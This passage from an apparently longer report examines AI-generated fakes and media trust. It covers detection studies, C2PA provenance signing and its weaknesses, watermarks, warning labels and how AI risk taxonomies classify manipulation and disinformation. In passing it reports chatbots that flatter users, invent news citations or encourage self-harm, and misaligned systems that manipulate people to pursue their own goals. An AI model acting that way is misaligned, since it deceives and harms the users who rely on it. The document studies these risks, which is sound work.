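The question of whether AI made something may not have a yes-or-no answer either. Habgood-Coote defines "deepfake" so broadly that it includes a photograph from a camera whose autofocus uses deep learning, which he admits is somewhat unintuitive. Many phones now use AI to sharpen and brighten pictures as they take them. The minister could therefore truthfully say that AI had altered the video from the hotel bar, and let voters conclude there had been no bribe.

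## Trust in media: measured changes, labels and proof of origin

The harm comes from a mismatch between how much people trust a source and how reliable it is. Low trust in media is therefore not harmful in itself. A voter who trusts videos less because fakes have become common, for example, is responding correctly to weaker evidence.

Suppose a reader gets 90% of her news from a newspaper that is right 95% of the time and the rest from a website that is right 40% of the time. She believes 70% of what she reads in either, so she trusts the newspaper 25 points too little and the website 30 points too much. An alarming programme about deepfakes then lowers her trust in both to 50%. Her trust in the website is now only 10 points too high, but her trust in the newspaper is 45 points too low. Weighted by how much she reads of each, the average gap between her trust and their accuracy has grown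 from about 26 points to about 42. If a survey asked only how much she trusts the news, her answer would fall by 20 points, but it might fall just as much if both sources had become less reliable and she had noticed.

An outlet can also lose trust because of someone else's mistakes. Şimşek warns in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI* that readers may blame a news organisation for errors in AI summaries of its work. In January 2025, Apple suspended its AI news alerts after the BBC complained that Apple was sending false notifications under the BBC's name.

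### How well people and software recognise AI-made material

In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people take real humans for humans. If that rate is also 77%, they cannot tell the two apart. If it is 95%, they have some ability to do so, and would judge 59% of their partners correctly if half were human.

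In another study, listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker in 80% of cases. This is alarming because a fraudster could imitate a relative on the phone. But a listener may recognise whose voice a clone imitates and still suspect that a machine produced it, which may be one reason people do better with voices in other studies.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, which gave 34 estimates of how accurately people tell AI-made material from human-made material.

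| Material | Estimates | Clearly above chance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices | 3 | 3 | Korean listeners were right 75% of the time |
| Images | 7 | 3 | People spotted 64% of AI images, but only 29% of those from one generator |
| Text | 24 | 2 | Trainee teachers were right about 50% of student essays |

Ramos concludes that people in general do not reliably beat chance. However, he used the number of judges as the sample size even when each judged many items, so a study with few judges could hardly show skill. Two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme recognised AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their study isn't among the eight results clearly above chance. The count of eight therefore probably understates what some people can do.

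Accuracy also depends on whether people are looking for AI. In a study of 21 women, those who knew their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. Experience may help more than training. According to the research summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), training raises accuracy on text only to about 55%, but people who use language models for writing every day recognise AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) notes that most experiments test people alone on a fixed set of items, whereas members of an online forum can compare what they notice.

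People may be better at judging whether a text is true than whether a machine wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised AI authorship in 44.6% of truthful AI texts and 58.6% of fake ones. They correctly judged the truthful texts to be true 65.8% of the time and the fake ones to be false 75.1% of the time. The paper suggests that a propagandist could use accurate AI-written articles to build up a source's credibility before publishing fabrications.

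Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which deepfake detection software did about 50% worse on real-world fakes than on researchers' usual test collections. Those collections are out of date, so a high score on them is a poor guide to how well a detector will handle fakes from a new generator.

When fakes are rare, most of the warnings from even a good detector can be wrong. If 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos will flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine videos. Only about 15% of its warnings are correct. A journalist could still use it to decide which videos to examine first, but a platform that deleted every flagged video would mostly delete genuine ones.

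### What long-run surveys can show

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* asks people in dozens of countries each year whether they trust most news most of the time. The share who said yes was 44% in 2021, 42% in 2022 and 40% in each year from 2023 to 2025.

Generative AI probably doesn't explain most of that decline, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, only a couple of months before the fieldwork for the 2023 survey. Trust then stayed level while image and video generators improved greatly. These generators may still have done damage, since trust might otherwise have recovered from its fall after the pandemic.

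To attribute a trend in trust to AI, researchers would need to know how trust would have changed without it. AI tools reached most countries at about the same time, so no comparable group of countries went without them. Elections, wars and changes in social media also affected trust during those years, and the set of countries in the survey changed slightly. The survey question also doesn't measure how reliable the news was, so even a clear effect of AI would not show whether people had become too suspicious.

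### Experiments on fakes and warnings

Experiments can isolate a cause, but they usually cover only minutes or weeks. *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020), an early example, found that a political deepfake was more likely to leave people uncertain than to deceive them, and that this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

Warnings about AI might have a similar effect. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested this on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. Some watched a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and an image generator to fake a news story, in this case one claiming that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Others watched a similar video about making art, and a control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news items, four genuine and four faked with AI, and judged whether each event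 had happened.

People who had seen the disinformation video had about 16% higher odds of calling a news item false than the control group. They were no better at telling genuine news from fake, and they also doubted genuine items more. The same blanket suspicion makes the reader in the first example worse off. Tulin and colleagues argue that it is likely to cause more mistakes than habitually believing the news, because most of the news people see is accurate.

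The result is fragile, though. The analysis treated some 7,000 judgments as independent although each person made eight, which tends to exaggerate certainty. When the researchers instead calculated each person's overall leaning towards "true" or "false", they found no significant difference between the groups. *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust* (Lubag, 2024) describes an experiment that is consistent with the original result, in which misinformation warnings and fact-checks lowered the credibility of accurate news as well.

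People who say they trust the news less may still turn to a reliable source more often. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In early 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two picture quizzes. One asked which of two images AI had made, and the other asked which countries the photographs came from. Readers got 28% of the AI questions right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers.

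The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news outlets and platforms, including the newspaper itself, by an average of about 0.05. Yet over the next three days they visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more than the other group, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Fakes make every source less reliable, but they harm a newspaper less if it can check its pictures. Its advantage over other sources therefore grows, so a reader can reasonably need it more even while trusting it less than before.

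The finding may not apply to people who avoid the news. About 94% of participants already subscribed, and the extra visits came mainly from heavy readers. One of the researchers works for the newspaper, which has a commercial interest in the result. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern about misinformation.

### How signed records work

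If people and detectors cannot reliably recognise fakes, another approach is to record where genuine files come from. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. It works as follows:

1. A camera or program records facts about a file, such as when it made the file and whether it used AI.
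2. It computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds the hash to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate identifies the key's owner, and a separate service can confirm the time of signing.
4. It attaches the signed record, called a manifest, to the file. If someone later combines several pictures, C2PA's system can list each one in the new record along with its history.
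5. The viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

If every step works, the viewer learns that the owner of a particular key made certain statements about this file, and that nobody has since changed the file or the statements. The viewer must still decide whether to believe the statements. C2PA's *Content Credentials* bases that trust on the signer's identity, and Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a valid record does not prove that the content is true. They work for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, so they have little reason to understate what its standard can do. The film-makers who staged naval battles with toy boats could have used a signing camera and produced valid records.

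Signed records could still help people who have no reputation. The Japanese reporter who recorded an official harassing her had only her word that the recording was genuine. If her phone had signed it, the manufacturer would in effect have vouched that the sound came from a microphone.

That depends on the security of the phone. Young and colleagues say that ordinary offline devices cannot give high-confidence results, and that manufacturers need to protect the signing process inside the hardware. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a man getting a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking tool still marked the signature as valid, another marked it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation.

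Their security analysis found other faults. The standard lets devices leave some information, such as location, outside the protected part of a file, so a false location can appear beside a valid signature. Some records also stop working. An image from an Arizona government trial passed its check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues consider the idea promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence. A newer version of the standard and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone include some of their suggested changes, but the April 2026 version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

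### What a missing record means

Proof of origin most often fails because a file has no record of where it came from. Signing is optional, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. A forger can also delete a record that identifies a picture as AI-made. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that viewers could deter such deletion only by treating a missing record as suspicious, which requires nearly all genuine material to carry one.

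A missing camera record is stronger evidence that a video is fake when more genuine videos keep their records. Suppose a video is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and fakes never carry a valid record. If only 5% of genuine videos reach viewers with their records intact, a video without one still has a 49% chance of being genuine, so the missing record barely changes the odds. If 95% keep their records, that chance falls to about 5%.

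The second situation hinders forgers, but also anyone with an old phone or a copy from a messaging app. Their genuine videos would look as suspicious as fakes, and a guilty politician could dismiss them because they lack a record. Young and colleagues warn of this risk and call for public education and research on how to display records. Platforms could help more by keeping records intact, since viewers shouldn't have to learn which apps delete them.

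### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot that removes the attached record. An image generator can adjust pixels in a pattern too faint for people to see, and a detector designed for that pattern can check for it. Audio watermarks work similarly, using inaudible changes to the sound.

One common method of watermarking text secretly divides the vocabulary in half before each word and makes the generator favour one half. Ordinary writing should contain 100 favoured words in every 200, give or take 7, so a count of 140 is very unlikely to be chance. In a 20-word message, the same proportion is only 14 favoured words, which could easily be a coincidence. Paraphrasing also weakens the pattern, because the new words are chosen without using the secret division.

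A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's generator produced the material, unless somebody has forged it. The lack of one is only weak evidence that the material wasn't AI-generated, because whoever made it may have used a generator that doesn't add watermarks, or downloaded a model and switched off its watermarking. Skilled attackers can also remove watermarks from pictures and sound with little loss of quality. Companies hesitate to publish their detectors because attackers could use them to check whether a removal had worked.

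Young and colleagues recommend combining watermarks with signed records. The watermark carries an identification number. If an upload strips the detailed record, the more durable watermark can remain, and a checking tool can use its number to retrieve a copy of the record from a database. They also considered *fingerprints*, codes computed from a picture's general appearance so that a slightly altered copy still matches. Fingerprints require a database of known pictures and sometimes match the wrong one, so they would leave their use to investigators who can examine each match by hand.

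Attackers can also use these tools to discredit genuine material, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. Suppose a newspaper publishes a genuine photograph of a minister taking a bribe. One of his supporters uses an AI editor to change a patch of wallpaper and posts the result, which a platform correctly labels as modified with AI. Viewers may conclude that AI added the bribe. Young and colleagues suggest showing which part of a picture changed, ideally next to the original.

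### Whether labels help

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which warnings raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-made videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. According to PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings*, the researchers told viewers that at least one video in a series had been altered, without saying which. The result is good evidence that general warnings don't make people good at detecting fakes, but it doesn't show what happens when a platform labels a specific fake. The researchers concluded that platforms may do better to build trust in outside authentication than to train viewers to spot fakes.

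*The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports that deepfakes continued to influence viewers who had been warned, even those who believed the warning and knew that the video was fake. An accurate label may correct what someone thinks about the origin of a video without undoing the impression it made of the person in it.

Labels can also make unlabelled fakes more credible. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, people became more likely to believe the false headlines without them. This response is partly rational. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 videos are fake and a platform labels 80 of the fakes. Only 20 of the remaining 920 videos are fake, so a viewer can be about 98% sure that an unlabelled video is real, up from 90% before.

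But the missed fakes are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 videos show politicians in scandals, and 10 of these are fakes by skilled forgers who got past the platform. An unlabelled scandal video then has a one in four chance of being fake, the same as before the labels. A viewer who has learned to rely on the labels may still be 98% sure that it is real. The platform has made people's trust more accurate for most videos but less accurate for the ones that forgers care about most. The platform could reduce the damage by telling viewers that it checks only some videos, or that an unlabelled video has not passed any test.

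### Comparison with Walter's brands and certificates

Walter wanted certificates for reliable information, much as a fair trade stamp certifies conditions on a plantation. C2PA's signatures only identify who signed a file and show whether it has been changed since. That helps people who already know the signer, but a signature doesn't mean that anyone has checked whether the signer is reliable.

He also asked who would be entitled to issue certificates and who would judge them. C2PA relies on a list of trusted signers, a list of trusted time-stamping services and a programme that approves products (C2PA, 2025). Golaszewski and colleagues object that approval rests largely on companies' own reports and that nobody examines the code. The Nikon case partly supports Walter's hope that reputation would keep certifiers honest, because an outsider could test the camera and publish the result. But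 revoking the certificate did little to help people whose checking tool ignored the revocation.

The German experiment is more encouraging for his other idea, trusted brands. Readers who had just seen how hard it is to recognise AI images went back to a newspaper they knew, so a reputation for checking may become more valuable as fakes improve. Forgers can exploit that reputation by imitating an outlet's broadcasts and cloning its presenters' voices. Signatures would help, because copying a presenter's voice does not give a forger the broadcaster's secret key. But viewers would still have to notice that a signature was missing, and the broadcaster's genuine clips would often lack one too, because most uploads remove it.

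## How published taxonomies sort these risks

A risk taxonomy is a set of categories for the ways something can go wrong. A company can use one as a checklist before it releases a product, and people who keep records of AI incidents can use one to count similar events together. It can also prevent misunderstandings when people use the same term for different risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) point out in *The AI Risk Repository* that "privacy" may refer to a model leaking its training data or to a citizen's freedom from government surveillance. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for risks that result from widespread use of AI across society, whereas the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

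A good taxonomy should pass four tests:

1. Its categories do not overlap.
2. It leaves out nothing important.
3. Different people sort the same cases in the same way.
4. Knowing the category helps someone decide what to do.

It is hard to make a taxonomy useful while avoiding overlaps, gaps and disagreements over classification. A taxonomy with the single category "harm from AI" would have none of these problems, but it would not help anyone make decisions. Splitting that category makes it more useful but creates borderline cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open problem whether incident categories can avoid both overlaps and gaps without becoming too coarse to be informative.

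### From six areas to 1,725 risks

In 2022, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published a taxonomy of risks from language models with six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards such as leaks of private data, misinformation harms, malicious uses, human-computer interaction harms, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), which introduces a set of test questions for chatbots, summarizes an earlier version of the scheme. In that version, misinformation harms arise when a model gives high probability to false or poor information, malicious uses when someone deliberately exploits the model, and interaction harms when people converse with it.

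*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), the earlier version of the 2022 taxonomy, already separated disinformation from misinformation. It lists cheaper and more effective disinformation under malicious uses, and false or misleading information under misinformation harms. The 2022 taxonomy includes manipulation in two areas, as something malicious users do to their targets and as something that a human-like chatbot makes easier. It leaves out fake photographs and videos because it covers only language models.

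Slattery and colleagues compiled existing lists of risks into a database, the MIT AI Risk Repository, which now contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They first tried to sort the risks into Weidinger's six areas, but many did not fit, especially those about safety failures in AI systems, attacks on their security, and competition between developers. They revised the categories and sorted again until they could place all the relevant risks, and ended up with seven domains and 24 subdomains. The new domain, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", includes AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, a form of misalignment that had no place in Weidinger's areas.

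The average document in the database covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, which is good evidence that most lists have gaps. The number of entries for a risk doesn't show how common the harm is, because a risk that appears in 50 documents gets 50 entries even if it has never happened.

Slattery and colleagues also classify each risk by its cause, using a scheme they adapted from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of ways that AI could become dangerous. They ask three questions:

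- Who caused it, a human or an AI system?
- Was it intentional, meaning an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, or unintentional?
- Did it happen before or after the system's release?

Each risk gets exactly one answer per question, which can be "other". Fake news that a propagandist writes with a language model counts as human, intentional and after release. A news source that a chatbot invents usually counts as AI, unintentional and after release. In the database, 42% of the risks come from AI systems and 38% from humans, while 35% are intentional and 35% are unintentional.

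The domains sort some risks by cause, although they are meant to describe effects and leave causes to this second scheme. The misinformation domain includes information that AI systems spread "inadvertently", while disinformation belongs to the domain for malicious actors. A false report that a bank has failed would have the same effect on depositors whether a chatbot produced it by mistake or a propagandist ordered it, but the two cases belong to different domains. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that AI-generated disinformation fits both domains, and they put such risks in the single most relevant category when they sorted the database.

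### Schemes with a narrower purpose

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its generative AI profile in July 2024 for organisations that have to manage these risks. It lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. "Confabulation" is its term for false statements that a model makes confidently. "Information integrity" covers content that blurs fact and fiction, including deepfakes and disinformation campaigns. "Human-AI configuration" covers problems in how people relate to a system, such as relying on it too much or becoming emotionally attached. The profile is useful because it links the risks to actions that an organisation can take. But manipulation has no entry of its own, so a company worried about a flattering chatbot would have to look under human-AI configuration.

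Risto Uuk and colleagues' *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) uses the AI Act's sense of "systemic", so it covers only large-scale threats to societies or economies. Based on a rapid review of 86 documents, it lists 13 categories of risk and, separately, 50 sources that contribute to them. The categories include "Information" and "Democracy", the second of which covers the erosion of public trust in institutions. The paper classes AI's ability to persuade people and the difficulty of telling synthetic content from authentic content as sources rather than categories of risk.

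Separating sources from risks makes sense because the same persuasive model could damage an election and help a government keep control of its citizens. The list of sources is less well organized. It separates the ability to persuade from the widespread use of persuasion tools, and it puts convincing deepfakes under limitations in a model's accuracy, although making one takes considerable ability. Uuk and colleagues called the taxonomy a first version and planned to refine it.

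Bengio and colleagues divide the risks in the *International AI Safety Report* into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They list fabricated information under malfunctions, and influence and manipulation under malicious use. However, the chapter on influence and manipulation also discusses sycophancy and emotional dependence, which can harm users without anyone intending it, and refers readers to the sections on loss of control and human autonomy. The categories therefore work for organising the report, but using them to classify individual cases would attribute malice to many developers who intended no harm. The 2026 edition deliberately omits bias and privacy to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

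Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, start from political institutions instead of models. They picture government as a loop in which citizens send in votes, comments and complaints, officials turn these into decisions, and the public learns of the decisions and responds. They then identify seven ways that AI could disrupt the loop:

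- Public debate narrows because many people rely on similar models.
- Personalized chatbots harden each user's existing beliefs.
- Officials receive more submissions than they can read.
- Plausible content arrives faster than anyone can check it.
- Nobody can audit the decisions AI systems make.
- Governments that buy AI systems import the developer's values.
- Power shifts to those who control AI as institutions come to need citizens less.

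The authors list flattery as a danger to society, but say it becomes one only if chatbots replace sources that used to expose people to disagreement, long-term memory becomes widespread, and companies gain more from keeping users than from correcting them. They present the seven entries in their list as representative examples, so omissions don't count against it.

They also classify each risk by how it relates to alignment, which is their most useful addition for judging Walter's claim. The flood of content would persist however well aligned the models were. Current alignment methods help harden beliefs because they reward answers that satisfy users. Better alignment research could reduce the auditing problem, for example by making a model's stated reasoning closer to how it actually reached a decision. In a draft a month earlier, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues listed six failure modes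 and said that sociopolitical risks would persist even if researchers solved alignment. The later version is more plausible, because a model that flattered people less would surely harden fewer beliefs.

### Where Walter's categories end up

The table shows where each scheme puts manipulation, disinformation and loss of media veracity, with a separate column for loss of trust. Several placements are inferences, because the schemes do not use Walter's terms.

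| Scheme | Manipulation | Disinformation | Loss of media veracity | Loss of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues (2022) | Malicious uses; human-computer interaction | Malicious uses | No clear place | Consequence of misinformation |
| Slattery and colleagues | Malicious actors; human-computer interaction; AI system safety | Malicious actors | Split between misinformation and malicious actors | Partly a subdomain of its own |
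| NIST profile | Partly human-AI configuration | Information integrity | Information integrity | Consequence |
| Uuk and colleagues | Source of risk | Information; democracy | Source of risk | Risk of its own, for trust in institutions |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, including unintended forms | Malicious use | Mostly malicious use | Consequence |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Hardening of beliefs | Flood of content | Flood of content | Consequence of the flood |

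Of the three risks, manipulation is the most scattered. In the MIT repository, it appears in the descriptions of five subdomains across three domains. These cover political actors manipulating the public, fraudsters manipulating their victims, people becoming easier to manipulate when they trust a chatbot too much, misaligned systems that might use manipulation to pursue their own goals, and the ability to manipulate people as a dangerous capability in itself. (The word also appears under security, where it means tampering with an AI system.) A company that checked only the domain for malicious actors would consider propaganda and scams but could miss a chatbot that had learned to flatter people.

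Walter puts all three problems under alignment, but none of the six schemes does. In the MIT repository, misalignment is one of 24 subdomains, and that subdomain covers manipulation only when an AI system uses it against human goals.

Whether a taxonomy treats loss of trust as a risk or a consequence affects how harms are counted. If a propaganda campaign goes in one category and the resulting loss of trust in another, a database may count the same harm twice. But if loss of trust appears only as a consequence of campaigns, the database will miss losses with other causes, such as an honestly labelled film that shows viewers how realistic generated video has become. It is probably better to list loss of trust separately and record its suspected causes alongside it, much as Uuk and colleagues separate risks from sources.

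The MIT repository defines its subdomain "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality" more narrowly than the title suggests. The definition covers highly personalized misinformation that creates filter bubbles, in which people see only what matches their beliefs. Someone who saw the same deepfakes as everyone else and stopped believing the evening news would fit the title but not the definition. The definition also shouldn't depend on this one explanation of the harm, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research suggesting that filter bubbles are less dangerous than people have claimed.

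Category boundaries can also change what a survey seems to show. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort 36,793 negative effects of AI, taken from news articles in six countries, into the seven MIT domains. Depending on the country, 15% to 22% of articles covered misinformation, and 31% to 39% covered malicious actors and misuse. The paper notes that misinformation was not among the leading categories despite its prominence in research. But the scheme puts disinformation under malicious actors, along with scams and cyberattacks, so the figures don't measure how much attention the articles gave to false information overall.

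### Five cases

The following cases show how the schemes work in practice:

- **Flattering chatbot:** A user describes a quarrel with her sister, and a chatbot trained on users' ratings tells her she did nothing wrong.
- **Invented citation:** A chatbot supports a claim about an election with a link to a news article that does not exist.
- **State campaign:** A government secretly runs websites on which invented journalists publish false AI-written stories about a rival country.
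- **Faked video:** In March 2022, someone posted a deepfake of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, calling for surrender.
- **Dismissed video:** A minister claims that a genuine video of him taking a bribe is a deepfake.

The table gives the most likely category under each scheme, but only the treatment of fabricated information and sycophancy comes directly from Bengio and colleagues.

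| Case | Walter | Slattery and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering chatbot | Manipulation, loosely | Human-computer interaction | Malicious use (influence and manipulation) |
| Invented citation | Media veracity | Misinformation | Malfunction |
| State campaign | Disinformation | Malicious actors | Malicious use |
| Faked video | Disinformation and media veracity | Malicious actors | Malicious use |
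| Dismissed video | Disinformation and media veracity | Misinformation, loosely | No clear place |

Coders would probably disagree most about the flattering chatbot. Walter had feeds in mind when he wrote about manipulation, so a strict coder might leave this case out of Walter's scheme. Under the MIT scheme, one coder might choose human-computer interaction because the user could come to depend on the chatbot, another might choose misinformation because she now has a false belief about the quarrel, and a third might choose AI system safety because the developer wanted honest advice. Intent is also difficult to code, because flattery is an expected outcome if the system's goal is approval but an unexpected one if its goal is to give good advice.

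The invented citation is easier to classify, although a coder could attribute it to the model's lack of capability and move it from misinformation to AI system safety. It fits media veracity surprisingly well in Walter's scheme, since his question is whether an AI program fabricated a message or report.

Coders would mostly agree about the state campaign, but they might count it differently. If the websites published 100 stories, a database could record one incident or 100. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated search of a public database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Those 12 entries represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because one entry can describe many conversations.

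The Zelenskyy video could fall under MIT's subdomain for disinformation at scale or its subdomain for fraud and targeted manipulation, which includes impersonation. Its aim was plainly military or political, so disinformation fits better. A deepfake of a minister taking a bribe would be harder to place in the scheme of Bengio and colleagues, because the forger might want both to damage the minister's reputation and to change people's beliefs, which they discuss in separate sections.

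Coders can also confuse two subdomains because their numbers differ between sources. In the published paper, cyberattacks and weapons are subdomain 4.2 and fraud is 4.3, but the numbers are swapped on the database's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. If a coder records only "4.2", it could refer to either a voice-cloning scam or a biological weapon.

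The dismissed video is the hardest case because no AI system did anything. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near harm, requires that "an AI system is implicated". A coder could reject the case because the minister is lying about a genuine recording, or accept it because the lie would not be believable without video generators. In Walter's scheme, the viewer's doubt falls under media veracity and the minister's denial is disinformation, even though the video is genuine.

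### How often coders agree

Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether independent users would sort new risks the same way, and a single reviewer classified most of the risks in their database. They report a trial of selecting articles for the review, in which two people agreed on 21 of 23 articles, but this trial did not test how consistently people classify risks.

Many taxonomies have had little testing on real events. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) reports that the developers of three incident taxonomies tested them on 39, 41 and about 100 incidents. Several others relied on literature reviews or expert workshops.

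Raw agreement can be misleading because people sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two coders each label 70% of incidents as misuse and 30% as malfunction. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and disagree 42% of the time. A common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, compares actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. If the coders disagree on 20% of a large set of incidents, alpha is about 1 − 0.20/0.42, or 0.52. An alpha of 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect, so agreement on 80% of these incidents is only about halfway between the two.

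The most relevant test is *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. The researchers calculated alpha for a random sample of 150 incidents. Before the coders discussed their differences, agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. This is consistent with harms being easier to see than causes, and it is a bad sign for any scheme that requires coders to judge intention.

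*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a taxonomy of AI security incidents. Three coders who used it reached a mean agreement score of 0.71, which the paper calls good. But the coders had helped write the paper, and they classified only five incidents. They were also sorting security failures, which are probably easier to identify than manipulation.

Allaham and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 300 negative effects that they had sorted by hand into the MIT domains. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of relevant cases it found, was 0.90 out of 1. This score measures how well the model matched the human labels, not how well people would agree with each other. The score was lowest, at 0.76, for human-computer interaction, the domain where the flattering chatbot fits best. But news articles rarely covered that domain, so a few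 mistakes could have lowered its score considerably.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that clearer definitions, examples and procedures can reduce variation between coders but not remove it.

### A method, an intention and a condition

Better instructions could not make Walter's categories mutually exclusive, because the categories describe different kinds of thing. Manipulation is a method, disinformation involves an intention, and loss of media veracity is a state of the information environment in which people can't tell what is genuine. A single event can therefore fit all three.

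In January 2024, an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a synthetic imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November instead of voting in the presidential primary. The callers intended to deceive, so this was disinformation. They also exploited people's trust in a familiar voice and in a local official's telephone number, which many definitions would count as manipulation. The calls also gave voters a reason to doubt later, genuine messages from candidates. A database that allowed only one category per incident would record only one of these three aspects.

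Investigators also need different evidence for each. They can identify the method by studying the calls, but they have to trace the callers to establish the intention and study voters to measure the effect on later messages. A coder who starts with only a recording may know the method on the first day and the intention after a few months, but may never learn the wider effect.

One solution is to let coders apply as many labels as they need. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, gives each incident a single label for its cause but allows several for its MIT domain. Walter's categories would then become three yes-or-no questions with eight possible combinations of answers, including "no" to all three. Coders would no longer have to choose between disinformation and manipulation for the New Hampshire calls, but they would still have to agree on each label. If two coders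 agreed on each question 90% of the time, and their disagreements were independent across questions, they would agree on all three only about 73% of the time.

### Questions for a reader

Walter's defenders could reply that he meant his categories as questions for a reader rather than a classification system, and that questions can overlap without harm. Someone buying a used car should ask both whether it is stolen and whether the brakes work, even though some stolen cars have bad brakes. Sidhu and colleagues similarly argue that several taxonomies can coexist if they answer different questions, whereas conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because they determine what people have to do. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, although nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

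This defence works against the complaint about overlap but less well against the one about gaps, because none of the questions is about whether an honest source might be wrong. That is often the most useful thing to ask about a chatbot's answer. The questions also help readers more than developers. They can lead a reader who doubts a citation to look for the article, but they don't help a developer find out why the model invented it. In his second paper, Walter presents the categories as parts of the alignment problem, not just as questions for readers, so they have to identify problems that alignment research could work on.

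Researchers can also replace categories with sufficiently precise questions. Mengesha and colleagues propose a standard form that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. For invented citations, the question might be how many of a chatbot's sourced answers to British users about the news cite a non-existent article each month. Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating use separately from harm, since the number could double just because twice as many people asked about the news. Two teams could then compare their results without first agreeing whether an invented citation is misinformation, a malfunction or a loss of media veracity.

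## How developers and lawmakers apply the categories

Researchers can replace a vague category with a precise question, but companies and legislatures must also decide who has to answer it and what happens if the answer is bad. If a company treats manipulation as a dangerous capability, its staff test for it before release and may have to hold the product back. If the company treats it as a fault in the model's behaviour, the people who train the model have to correct it. If the company treats it as misuse, investigators look for the customers responsible and close their accounts, usually after some harm has occurred.

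### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model needs extra protection before release. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

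The procedure has four main steps:

1. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff run "early warning" tests.
2. If the results pass an alert level, they examine how close the model is to the threshold itself and plan a response.
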